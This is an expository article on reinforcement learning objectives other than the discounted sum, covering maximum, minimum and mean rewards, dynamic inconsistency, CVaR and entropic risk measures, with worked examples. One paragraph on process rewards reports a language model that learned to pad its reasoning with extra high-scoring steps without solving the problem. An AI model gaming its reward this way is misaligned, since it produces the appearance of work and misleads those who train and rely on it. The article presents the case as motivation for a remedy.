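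The choice of rule can change what an agent does even in a small problem. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid of gold mines in which an agent has 11 moves. The bottom row yields 27.5 in total, with no mine worth more than 6. The route along the top row yields 26.8, including a mine worth 9. In ten training runs each, an agent that maximised the discounted sum always took the bottom row, and an agent that maximised the highest discounted reward always took the top row.

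### Folding in one reward at a time

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that many rules for combining rewards can be computed backward from the end of a run, as the discounted sum can. Each rule begins with a starting value at the end of the run. An update then combines each reward with a summary of all the rewards after it, and a final step turns the summary into the return.

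| Rule | Starting value | Update with reward $r$ | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | $s = 0$ | $s \leftarrow r + \gamma s$ | $s$ |
| Discounted maximum | $m = -\infty$ | $m \leftarrow \max(r, \gamma m)$ | $m$ |
| Discounted minimum | $m = \infty$ | $m \leftarrow \min(r, \gamma m)$ | $m$ |
| Mean | $n = 0,\ s = 0$ | $n \leftarrow n+1,\ s \leftarrow s+r$ | $s/n$ |
| Variance | $n = 0,\ s = 0,\ q = 0$ | $n \leftarrow n+1,\ s \leftarrow s+r,\ q \leftarrow q+r^2$ | $q/n - (s/n)^2$ |

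For the mean and the variance, $n$ is the number of rewards, $s$ is their sum and $q$ is the sum of their squares. To find the mean of the rewards 4, 1 and 7, the agent starts with a count and sum of (0, 0). It adds the last reward, 7, to get (1, 7), then the 1 to get (2, 8), then the 4 to get (3, 12). Finally, it divides the sum by the count to get 12/3 = 4. The variance here measures how much the rewards fluctuate within one run, not how much the return differs between runs. The method does not cover the median, because no summary of fixed size is enough to compute it.

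In an environment without chance, these parts give a generalised Bellman equation for any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$\tau_\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \text{starting value} & \text{if the run ends in } s \\ r \triangleright \tau_\pi(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau_\pi(s)$ is the summary of all rewards the policy receives from state $s$ onward, $r$ is the reward in $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\triangleright$ is the update. Applying the final step to $\tau_\pi(s)$ gives the value of the state. With the discounted sum, the equation above is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy.

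If every run ends, the agent can solve the equation by working backward. An agent that starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly needs a further condition, which is that the update brings any two summaries closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

$$d(r \triangleright x,\ r \triangleright y) \le k\, d(x, y) \quad \text{for some } k < 1$$

Tang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the distance between any two solutions is zero, so there is only one solution if $d$ is nonzero between any two different summaries. The discounted sum, maximum and minimum meet the condition with $k = \gamma$.

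The mean does not meet this condition under the obvious measures of distance. Suppose $d$ is the difference between two means. The (count, sum) summaries (1, 3) and (3, 9) both have a mean of 3, so $d$ is zero. Folding a reward of 0 into each gives means of 1.5 and 2.25, which are 0.75 apart. If $d$ is the ordinary distance between the pairs of numbers, folding the same reward into both leaves it unchanged.

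In the equation for the best policy, the action is the one whose updated summary ranks highest. Tang and colleagues prove this equation for a policy that is at least as good as every other policy *from every state*. With some rules no such policy exists, because the best plan from the start is not the best plan from a state it passes through.

### When a better remainder makes a worse whole

A designer therefore has to check two things about a rule: whether the agent can compute it backward, and whether the agent will keep to the plans it produces. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, treat them in separate theorems. The theorem about the value of a fixed policy requires only that the environment, the return and the treatment of chance all break down into compatible steps. The theorem about the best policy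 adds monotonicity, which means that improving the value of the remainder always improves the value of the whole:

$$x < y \quad \text{implies} \quad r \odot x < r \odot y$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for whatever operation combines a reward with the value of what follows. If increasing the value of what follows always increases the combined value, an agent can choose the best continuation and ignore what it has already earned. The discounted sum meets this condition whenever $\gamma$ is positive.

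Using the mean can make an agent dynamically inconsistent. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 and then chooses between earning 2.5 three times and earning 3 once, after which the run ends. At the start, the agent prefers to earn 2.5 three times, because the mean over the whole run is then 1.875 rather than 1.5. After receiving the 0, if it averages only the remaining rewards, it prefers to earn 3 once, because a mean of 3 is higher than a mean of 2.5.

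| Continuation | Mean of the whole run | Mean of the continuation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 7.5/4 = 1.875 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3 |

At the start, the agent plans to take the three smaller rewards. After receiving the 0, an agent that averages only the remaining rewards takes the single 3 instead. Its preference reverses even though it has learned nothing new and does not discount. The longer continuation was better at the start because it spread the initial 0 over more steps, and this advantage disappears when the agent leaves the 0 out of the average.

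The length of the run is what causes the trouble. If $n$ rewards with mean $m$ follow a first reward $r$, the mean of the whole run is

$$\frac{r}{n+1} + \frac{n}{n+1}\, m$$

When every continuation has the same length, this is a constant plus a positive multiple of $m$, so the ranking cannot change. A designer can therefore safely use the mean in runs of fixed length, where it ranks plans exactly as an undiscounted sum does. When the agent can influence the length, the multiple depends on the continuation. Pitis's axioms allow it to depend on the state and the action but not on the continuation.

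The reversal would affect an agent trained with Tang and colleagues' version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state. When this version updates the starting state, it compares the two continuations with the 0 included, so it learns that the start is worth 1.875. In the next state it compares them without the 0, so the agent takes the 3 and finishes with a mean of 1.5 rather than the 1.875 that the other continuation would give.

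In deterministic settings, the maximum and the minimum pass a weaker form of the test: a better continuation never makes the overall result worse, but it may not improve it. If an agent has already earned 5, continuations with maxima of 3 and 4 both leave the overall maximum at 5. The agent is indifferent between them beforehand but prefers the 4 later. The two rankings differ, but acting on the later one does not lower the overall maximum. Rosas and colleagues' proof uses only this weaker property, so backward planning still finds a best plan.

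### The maximum under chance

The problem with using the maximum becomes serious when rewards are random. Suppose an agent tries to maximize the expected highest reward of a run. It has already earned a reward of 5, and it can now take either a certain reward of 6 or a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0.

| Choice | Average maximum, counting the 5 | Average maximum, forgetting the 5 |
|---|---|---|
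| Gamble on 10 or 0 | (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 |
| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 |

At the start, the gamble is better because the agent keeps the 5 if it loses. An agent that later forgets the 5 abandons its plan to gamble and takes the sure 6.

The maximum fails at an earlier step than the mean. A sure 5 and an even gamble on 10 or 0 have the same average, but after a reward of 5, the average maximum is 5 with the sure reward and 7.5 with the gamble. No formula can produce both answers from the reward already earned and the average value of what follows. The value of a fixed policy therefore has no Bellman equation in terms of averages alone, so there is no such equation to check for monotonicity.

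Researchers took some time to deal with this. Quah and Quek proposed the first method for maximising the highest reward in 2006, but they swapped the order of averaging and taking the maximum. Gottipati and colleagues corrected this with the equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r,\ \gamma\, Q(s', a')\big)\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The equation is exact when nothing is random. Otherwise it averages over later events before comparing them with the present reward, so it values the gamble above at max(5, 5) = 5 and the sure reward at max(5, 6) = 6.

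Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, show that the equation can select the wrong policy. In their example, the agent first receives 6. It then has an equal chance of receiving 12 or 0 under one policy, and 9 or 7 under the other. The average maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second, but Gottipati and colleagues' equation gives 6 and 8, so it selects the second. They also show that the equation never gives a value above the true average maximum. Cui and Yu (2023) had already found that randomness causes similar problems for other rules that replace the sum.

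A designer could also adopt Gottipati and colleagues' equation as the objective itself. The agent would then plan to take the sure 6 and do so, making it consistent without remembering anything. But its largest reward would average 6 instead of the 7.5 it could have averaged. The courier that applied its damage limit at every choice likewise became consistent but gave up some of what the original objective would have allowed.

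### Putting the past into the state

An agent can keep the original objective if its state includes the relevant part of the past. For the maximum, Veviurko and colleagues add the best reward so far, $y$, to the state. The value of a state is then the average of whichever is larger, $y$ or the best reward still to come. With $y = 5$, the gamble is worth 7.5 and the sure reward is worth 6, so the agent gambles as planned.

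If the agent discounts, it also has to rescale $y$ at every step:

$$y' = \frac{\max(r, y)}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the reward now is 5, a reward one step later has to exceed about 5.56 to raise the maximum. Veviurko and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly updating these values makes them converge to the correct ones.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, extend the repair to any function $f$ of the rewards. They add a record of past rewards to the state and replace each reward with the change it makes to $f$, as Bowling and colleagues did with the utility of a whole history:

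$$r'_t = f(r_0, \dots, r_t) - f(r_0, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

When the agent adds up the new rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and only the value of $f$ for the whole run remains. An ordinary agent that maximises an undiscounted sum therefore maximises the average of $f$. The new rewards in the example with the mean are as follows:

| Original rewards | New rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 1.25, 0.417, 0.208 | 1.875 |
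| 0, 3 | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the agent reaches the choice, its record contains a count of 1 and a sum of 0. The new rewards add up to 1.875 for the longer continuation and 1.5 for the shorter one, so it keeps to its plan. In the gamble example, the new rewards are improvements on the 5. The gamble adds either 5 or nothing, for an average of 2.5, and the sure 6 adds 1.

Nägele and colleagues give an example of why an agent that maximizes its minimum reward needs a record of past rewards. The agent first receives a reward of 1 or −1 at random, then chooses between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, this action is better, with an average minimum of 0.7. After a first reward of −1, the other action is better, because no later reward can raise the minimum and the first action may lower it. An agent that sees only its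 present situation cannot distinguish the two cases.

The record of past rewards is often small. It needs only one number for the maximum or the minimum, and two for the mean. In the worst case, it has to include every past reward.

Tang and colleagues count leaving the state unchanged as an advantage of their method, since a larger state can make the learning problem different and harder. But their summaries cover only future rewards, so they don't record whether the agent has already received a 5. Their method is the simpler choice for a discounted sum, or for a maximum or minimum when outcomes aren't random. For a mean over runs of varying length, or an average maximum when outcomes are random, an agent without a record of past rewards may abandon its plans.

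### What agents learned under different rules

Tang and colleagues first trained agents on a three-by-four grid with small, varying penalties along the way and a positive reward at the goal. The agent trained with the maximum ignored the penalties and took a short path. The agent trained with the minimum was more cautious, and the one trained with the mean favoured a high reward per step. Three random seeds led to the same behaviour for each.

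They then trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in a task called Lunar Lander, with four seeds for each rule.

| Rule | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Descends smoothly and saves fuel |
| Discounted maximum | Thrusts hard, flies erratically and risks a hard landing |
| Minimum | Descends cautiously and avoids sudden changes in thrust |
| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | Much like the sum, but slightly more aggressive |
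| Discounted sum minus variance | Stays in the air until the run ends |

The last agent avoids landing because a landing and a crash both produce one reward far from the others, which raises the variance. Suppose a landing brings nine rewards of 0 and then one of 100. Leaving discounting aside, the sum is 100 and the variance is 900, so landing scores 100 − 900 = −800, while hovering with no rewards scores 0. If the designer divides all rewards by 100, landing scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and becomes the better choice. Rescaling rewards by a positive constant never changes the best policy under a plain sum.

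Maximising the minimum reward did not always make agents careful, either. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, the lowest reward usually came from the penalty for using the motors. The agent kept that penalty low by not moving, and soon fell over. Maximising the minimum therefore makes an agent cautious only if the dangerous steps also have the lowest rewards.

Nägele and colleagues used Lunar Lander to test a penalty on the highest speed during the flight. The usual substitute penalizes the squared speed at every step, which an agent can add to its ordinary rewards. With five seeds at each setting, agents that used the true maximum consistently reached a better balance between low speed and a good landing.

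Using the maximum can also speed up learning when the task is to reach a goal. Veviurko and colleagues put an agent on a line of five states, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a smaller, distracting reward on the way. When training rarely included the step into the goal, the agent that used the maximum found the best policy much sooner. An agent that uses a sum must keep correcting its estimate for the goal step, because that estimate includes the value of what follows. With the maximum, the estimate is the highest reward, which does not change.

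For language models, using the minimum can remove an incentive to pad an answer. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a second model scores each reasoning step during training. When these scores were summed, the model being trained learned to produce more "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. If good steps score 0.9 and one wrong step scores 0.1, going from five good steps to ten raises the sum from 4.6 to 9.1 but leaves the minimum at 0.1. In an example from training, using the minimum made every step of a faulty solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step.

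### The portfolio test

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Both Nägele and colleagues and Tang and colleagues trained agents to divide money among 11 sector indices of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The researchers trained each agent on five years of data, evaluated it on the next year, and ran the final test on the year after that. They repeated this for ten overlapping periods.

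An older method rewards the agent at each step with an approximation called the differential Sharpe ratio. Nägele and colleagues' method computes the exact Sharpe ratio using a record of the past, and Tang and colleagues' method computes it recursively from future gains. The table gives the average Sharpe ratios in the test years, with their spreads.

| Method | Test by Nägele and colleagues | Test by Tang and colleagues |
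|---|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Exact ratio, with a record of the past | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Exact ratio, computed recursively | not tested | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

Tang and colleagues' method has the highest average, and they report that it was the best or close to the best in eight of the ten test years. But they used only five seeds, and the results varied widely between them. The method's lead of 0.64 over Nägele and colleagues' method is about 1.2 times the standard error estimated from this variation, so it could easily be due to chance.

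In Nägele and colleagues' test, using the exact ratio as the objective gave a clear advantage in the training years, at 13.33 against 10.51. The advantage disappeared in later years that the agents had not seen. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the agents had learned peculiarities of the training data.

### Open questions about random environments

Tang and colleagues extend their equation to random environments by tracking the full probability distribution of the summary. For a fixed policy, this solves the problem with the maximum. The agent records that the gamble leads to 10 or 0, takes the maximum of each outcome and the earlier 5 to get 10 or 5, and only then averages them to get 7.5. Choosing actions is harder, because an agent that reaches the gamble without a record of the 5 still cannot tell which option is better for the whole run.

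Tang and colleagues leave open how to rank and compare such distributions in general, and when repeated updates converge. Even for the ordinary discounted sum, Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that repeatedly choosing the best action is guaranteed to bring estimates of averages closer together, but not estimates of whole distributions. Tang and colleagues also leave for later work policies that depend on the past or on the date, which a rule like the average maximum may require.

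One of their own algorithms, a version of PPO, chooses actions partly at random during training. They acknowledge that it effectively maximises the aggregate of the expected rewards rather than the expected aggregate, and they argue that this is a useful objective in its own right. But it is the wrong objective for a designer who wants the best single result on average. The expected rewards in the gamble are 5 and 5, so their maximum is 5, and the agent would prefer the sure 6.

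## Adding risk aversion

An agent that maximises its average return is indifferent between a certain 50 and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. Most people would take the certain 50, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024) note in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*. A designer may want the agent to do the same, for example because one disastrous run would do more harm than many good runs could make up for. The designer then replaces the average over runs with a risk measure, which turns the whole distribution of returns into one number.

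### Three measures of risk

Write $X$ for the return, which varies from run to run. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha q_X(u)\, du$$

Here $q_X(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, the level that separates the worst fraction $u$ of returns from the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible return. The mean-variance objective subtracts a penalty for spread:

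$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(X)$$

The entropic measure averages an exponential of the return and then converts the result back into units of reward:

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

The exponential grows quickly as $X$ falls, so bad returns dominate the average. A larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion. For small $\beta$, the entropic measure is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

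The certain 50 is worth 50 under all three measures. The chance of 1,000 is worth 0 under the CVaR of the worst 95 per cent, 26.3 under the mean-variance objective with $\lambda = 0.0005$, and 32.1 under the entropic measure with $\beta = 0.001$.

The mean-variance objective penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. With $\lambda = 0.002$, the chance of 1,000 is worth −45, so the agent would refuse the ticket even if it were free. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite work by Mannor and Tsitsiklis showing that mean-variance criteria can produce counter-intuitive policies, and that the best policy can be computationally intractable to find.

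### How CVaR reverses a plan

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR, here the mean of the worst 75 per cent of returns. Each run starts with a coin toss. On heads, the run ends with a return of 0. On tails, the agent chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 10.

| Plan for tails | CVaR from the start | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 1.33 | 4 |
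| Gamble on 3 or 10 | (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3)/0.75 = 1.00 | (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 5.33 |

At the start the agent plans to take the 4, but when the coin lands tails it gambles. The reversal comes about as follows:

1. From the start, the worst 75 per cent of cases includes every case of heads, which is 50 per cent of the total.
2. That leaves 25 per cent for tails, or half of the tails cases. The agent therefore judges its choice on tails by the worst half of the outcomes, which is 4 for the certain reward and 3 for the gamble. The 10 does not count at all.
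3. After tails, the agent applies the 75 per cent to the tails cases alone. This takes in all the 3s and half of the 10s, and the gamble's score rises to 5.33.

The gamble becomes the better choice once more than about 58 per cent of the tails cases count. The agent learned how the coin landed, but its plan already specified what to do if the coin landed tails, so learning this cannot justify the change. Discounting plays no part in the change either.

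Like the courier with a limit on average damage, this agent violates independence, because mixing both options with the same chance of receiving 0 reverses its preference. The mean-variance objective can also produce this reversal, as the next table shows for $\lambda = 0.15$. The entropic measure with $\beta = 0.5$ ranks the gamble first both before and after mixing.

| Measure | Start: take the 4 | Start: gamble | After tails: take the 4 | After tails: gamble |
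|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 3.25 | 4 | 6.50 |
| CVaR, worst 75% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Mean-variance | 1.40 | 0.75 | 4 | 4.66 |
| Entropic | 1.13 | 1.17 | 4 | 4.33 |

### Which measures allow planning backward

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study which measures of the return an agent can maximise exactly by planning backward when there is a last step, no discounting and no record of the past. They show that any such measure, including the entropic one, must have two properties, independence and translation. Translation means that adding the same constant to every return leaves the ranking unchanged. The measure needs this property because the agent chooses without knowing what it has already earned.

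CVaR has only the second property, and the probability of reaching a target has only the first. For example, an agent that maximizes its probability of a return of at least 10 prefers an even gamble on 10 or 0 to a certain 4 if it has nothing so far, but prefers the certain 4 if it already has 6.

Together the two properties leave very little. A continuous measure that satisfies independence ranks returns by the average of some utility function $f$, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed. By translation, $f(x + c)$ must rank all gambles as $f(x)$ does, so for every constant $c$ there must be a positive $a(c)$ and a $b(c)$ with

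$$f(x + c) = a(c)\, f(x) + b(c)$$

The only continuous, increasing functions that do this are straight lines, which give the average, and exponentials, which give the entropic measure. A negative $\beta$ is also possible and makes the agent seek risk.

An agent could instead use distributional reinforcement learning to learn the full distribution of returns from each state. Marthe and colleagues prove that this does not enlarge the class of objectives the agent can optimize by working backward. The agent has more information about the future, but it still lacks information about the past and the branches it did not take. This restriction applies to choosing actions, and an agent can easily compute the variance of the return backward for a fixed policy.

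A designer who wants CVaR therefore has to give the agent a record of the past or change the objective.

### Recording the reward so far

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how an agent can maximise CVaR by keeping such a record. Their method starts from another formula for the same quantity:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \Big)$$

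Here $z$ is a threshold, and $\max(z - X, 0)$ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below it. Once $z$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall. That objective satisfies independence, so the agent can plan backward if it knows how far it still is from the threshold. It repeats this planning for many values of $z$ and picks the best one.

In the coin example, the best threshold is 4. On tails, the certain 4 has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.5, so the agent takes the 4 as planned. An agent that recalculates CVaR after tails gambles because it in effect raises its threshold to 10, and recording the original threshold prevents this.

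Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the method to many other objectives. They call the record the *stock* and update it after each reward $r$ by

$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}$$

For a threshold $z$, the stock starts at $-z$. If $z$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the first reward is 1, the new stock is (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10. The agent still needs 10 to reach the threshold, because later rewards count for a tenth less.

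With the stock in the state, backward planning can maximise the average of any utility function if the task has a last step and no discounting. For tasks without a last step, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method works under further conditions, which CVaR's shortfall meets. They also give an example where it fails. An agent is meant to maximise the probability that its discounted return is above 0. At each step it can end the run for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0. Discounting shrinks a delayed reward but keeps it positive, so waiting one more step before ending the run is always as good as ending it now, and an agent that settles the tie by waiting never collects anything. The stopping problem had the same outcome because its weights were inconsistent. In this example, though, the objective ranks waiting forever last, and the failure comes from planning one step at a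 time with a utility function that jumps at 0.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep learning agent, DηN, that takes the stock as an input. They tested it in small grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could reach different chosen scores depending on its starting stock. Similarly, an agent trained to collect a set number of apples would collect three if its stock started at −3 and two if it started at −2.

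This remedy keeps the original objective but has drawbacks. The stock can take any value, so the agent has more situations to learn about. The threshold also depends on where the run began, so, as with the couriers, two identical agents would choose differently if one was switched on before the toss and the other after it. Once an agent is certain to finish above its threshold, it has no reason to earn more, because CVaR ignores the best cases.

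### Recording the risk level instead

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and others proposed a record that seemed more convenient. CVaR also equals the lowest average that an imaginary opponent can produce by shifting probability between outcomes without multiplying any outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. For the coin with $\alpha = 0.75$, the opponent raises the chance of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, the maximum allowed, which lowers the chance of tails to 1/3.

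This turns the CVaR of a plan into a weighted average of CVaRs at the next step, each with its own risk level. If the opponent multiplies the probability of a branch by $m$, the risk level there becomes $\alpha m$. After tails, the risk level is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which matches the earlier finding that only the worst half of the tails cases counts. An agent that applies this level takes the 4 as planned.

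A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than a running total is. One table of values also appeared to give the best policy for every starting risk level. Many later methods used the idea, including some for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this method does not reliably find the best policy, however fine the grid. In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. B gives 10. In A, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of −50. The table gives the average return for three of the probabilities that the opponent can assign to A, once the opponent has also made the gamble as unfavourable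 as it can.

| Probability the opponent gives to A | Take the certain 0 | Gamble | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The opponent responds to a policy by choosing the probability that gives the policy the lowest value. The CVaR is 0 for taking the 0 and −14 for gambling, so the best achievable value is 0. The method of Chow and colleagues first takes the higher number in each row and then lets the opponent choose a row, which gives 4. This assumes that the agent can take the 0 when the opponent makes A unlikely and gamble when the opponent makes A certain. But the opponent is only a device for calculating CVaR, and a real agent in A has to choose one or the other.

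The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level, because the agent then has no choice to make after the opponent's move. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar method works for value at risk, which is a quantile of the return, because its formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and two maxima can be swapped without changing the result. Their proof about the CVaR decomposition does not affect methods that record the reward so far.

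*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the error to how the method evaluates policies. It shows that when a policy's actions depend on the recorded risk level, the method can overvalue the policy but never undervalues it. In a version of the example above, the method's policy takes the certain 0 in A at risk levels up to 0.5 and gambles at higher ones. An agent that starts at 0.5 therefore takes the 0. Calculating the true CVaR requires the opponent to make A certain, but in the method this raises the risk level there to 1, where the policy gambles. The method's calculation therefore never includes the case that determines the policy's true CVaR, in which A is certain and the agent takes the 0.

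Godbout and Durand also prove that no algorithm can find a single policy that is best for every starting risk level. When they add a third action in A, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach A with a recorded level of 0.5, but each must then take a different action. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level a designer cares about.

### Applying the measure at every step

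CVaR of the whole return is a static risk measure, because it applies once, to the distribution seen from the start. A nested risk measure applies again at every step to the value of what follows. For CVaR, this gives the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \max_a \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\, \big]$$

where the randomness comes from the next state, $s'$. In the coin example with $\alpha = 0.75$, the agent values tails at 5.33, because it would gamble there. At the start it faces an even chance of 0 or 5.33, worth 1.78, and it plans to gamble. It keeps to this plan without a record of any kind. By the static measure, however, the plan is worth only 1.00, while taking the 4 would be worth 1.33.

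The number 1.78 is hard to interpret because it is an average over bad cases of an average over bad cases, and it does not describe any fraction of the runs. It also depends on when the agent gets information. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and an agent wins 1 unless it draws the one losing ticket out of four. The worst half of cases contains one loss and one win, so the draw is worth 0.5. Now suppose the agent instead tosses two coins, one after the other, and loses only if both land tails. The chance of losing is still one in four, but the nested value is 0, because after one tail the worst half of cases is a certain loss, and at the start the worst half is that first tail.

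Over long runs this can make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose a hundred coin tosses each give a reward of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The average total over the worst half of outcomes is about 46, but the nested CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0, because the worst half of each toss is tails. An agent with this objective would prefer a guaranteed total of 1 to the hundred tosses, although the chance that the tosses yield 1 or less is under one in $10^{28}$.

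### The entropic measure and the discount factor

The entropic measure avoids the choice between static and nested when there is no discounting, because the two versions are equal. If $Y$ is something that the agent learns along the way, the average of $e^{-\beta X}$ is the average over $Y$ of its conditional averages, so

$$\text{ERM}_\beta[X] = \text{ERM}_\beta\big[\text{ERM}_\beta[X \mid Y]\big]$$

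Discounting complicates this, because the measure does not scale with the reward. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that an agent may prefer one investment when it counts profits in dollars and another when it counts them in cents. To keep the same preferences, the designer has to divide $\beta$ by 100 when multiplying the rewards by 100. A discount factor also rescales rewards, and one line of algebra shows what it does to $\beta$:

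$$\text{ERM}_\beta[\gamma X] = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta\gamma X}\big] = \gamma \cdot \Big( -\frac{1}{\beta\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-(\beta\gamma) X}\big] \Big) = \gamma\, \text{ERM}_{\beta\gamma}[X]$$

Each step of delay therefore multiplies the risk aversion by $\gamma$, and at step $t$ it is $\beta\gamma^t$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \text{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s')\, \big]$$

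An agent that leaves $\beta$ unchanged when it replans can break its earlier plans. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette. At every second step, an agent chooses between a bold gamble, which gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a cautious one, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 1/2, so discounting makes the stakes at each choice a quarter of those at the previous one.

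| Choice | Risk aversion $\beta\gamma^t$ | Bold gamble | Cautious gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at step 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Second, at step 2 | 1/4 | 1.52 | 1.26 |

The best plan is to take the cautious gamble once and the bold one from then on. An agent that resets its risk aversion to 1 when it reaches step 2 takes the cautious gamble again, still planning to take the bold one next time. The same happens at every later step, so it never takes the bold gamble. The original plan is worth about 1.64 by the agent's first valuation, and its actual behavior is worth about 1.53.

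To avoid this, the agent needs a clock, even in a task with no last step. But it does not need to record its rewards, and it can eventually stop using the clock. As $\beta\gamma^t$ approaches 0, the entropic measure approaches the average, so the agent can switch to the ordinary best policy after some step $T$. Hau and colleagues prove that switching lowers the entropic measure of the return by at most $\beta\gamma^{2T}\Delta^2/8$, where $\Delta$ is the range of possible returns. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, switching after 50 steps lowers it by at most about 0.0003.

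The shrinking risk aversion follows from the objective, but it may not be what the designer wants. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that has run for 459 steps has about 1 per cent of its original risk aversion, so it accepts gambles it would have refused at the start. If the danger in a task does not fade with time, the designer should not discount only for convenience.

*Optimality of Stationary Policies in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR*, by Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, shows that policies that ignore the date can also be optimal without a discount, when the agent maximises total reward in tasks that eventually end. The designer still has to model the possible end of a run as a random event, not as a discount. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step for an agent that maximises the average, but not for a risk-averse agent, because the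 end of the run is itself a risk. With $\beta = 1$, a certain reward of 0.9 is worth 0.9 to such an agent, but a 90 per cent chance of a reward of 1 is worth only 0.84.

A designer can also fix $\beta$ and apply the entropic measure separately at each step, as a nested measure. In Jaquette's example, the agent then plans to take the cautious gamble every time and does so. The agent is consistent without tracking time, but with discounting, the nested measure no longer equals the entropic measure of the return. Learning with the nested measure can also be hard. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) derives sample bounds that grow exponentially with $|\beta|/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the exponent. The likely reason is that rare disasters have a large effect on the measure. With $\beta = 0.1$, a return that is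 100 lower has about 22,000 times the weight in the exponential average, so the agent may need to see events that happen once in tens of thousands of runs.

### Using the entropic measure to approximate CVaR

The meaning of $\beta$ depends on the units of reward, so designers may find it hard to choose. The entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces it with a fraction $\alpha$ that has the same role as in CVaR:

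$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0} \Big( \text{ERM}_\beta(X) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \alpha \Big)$$

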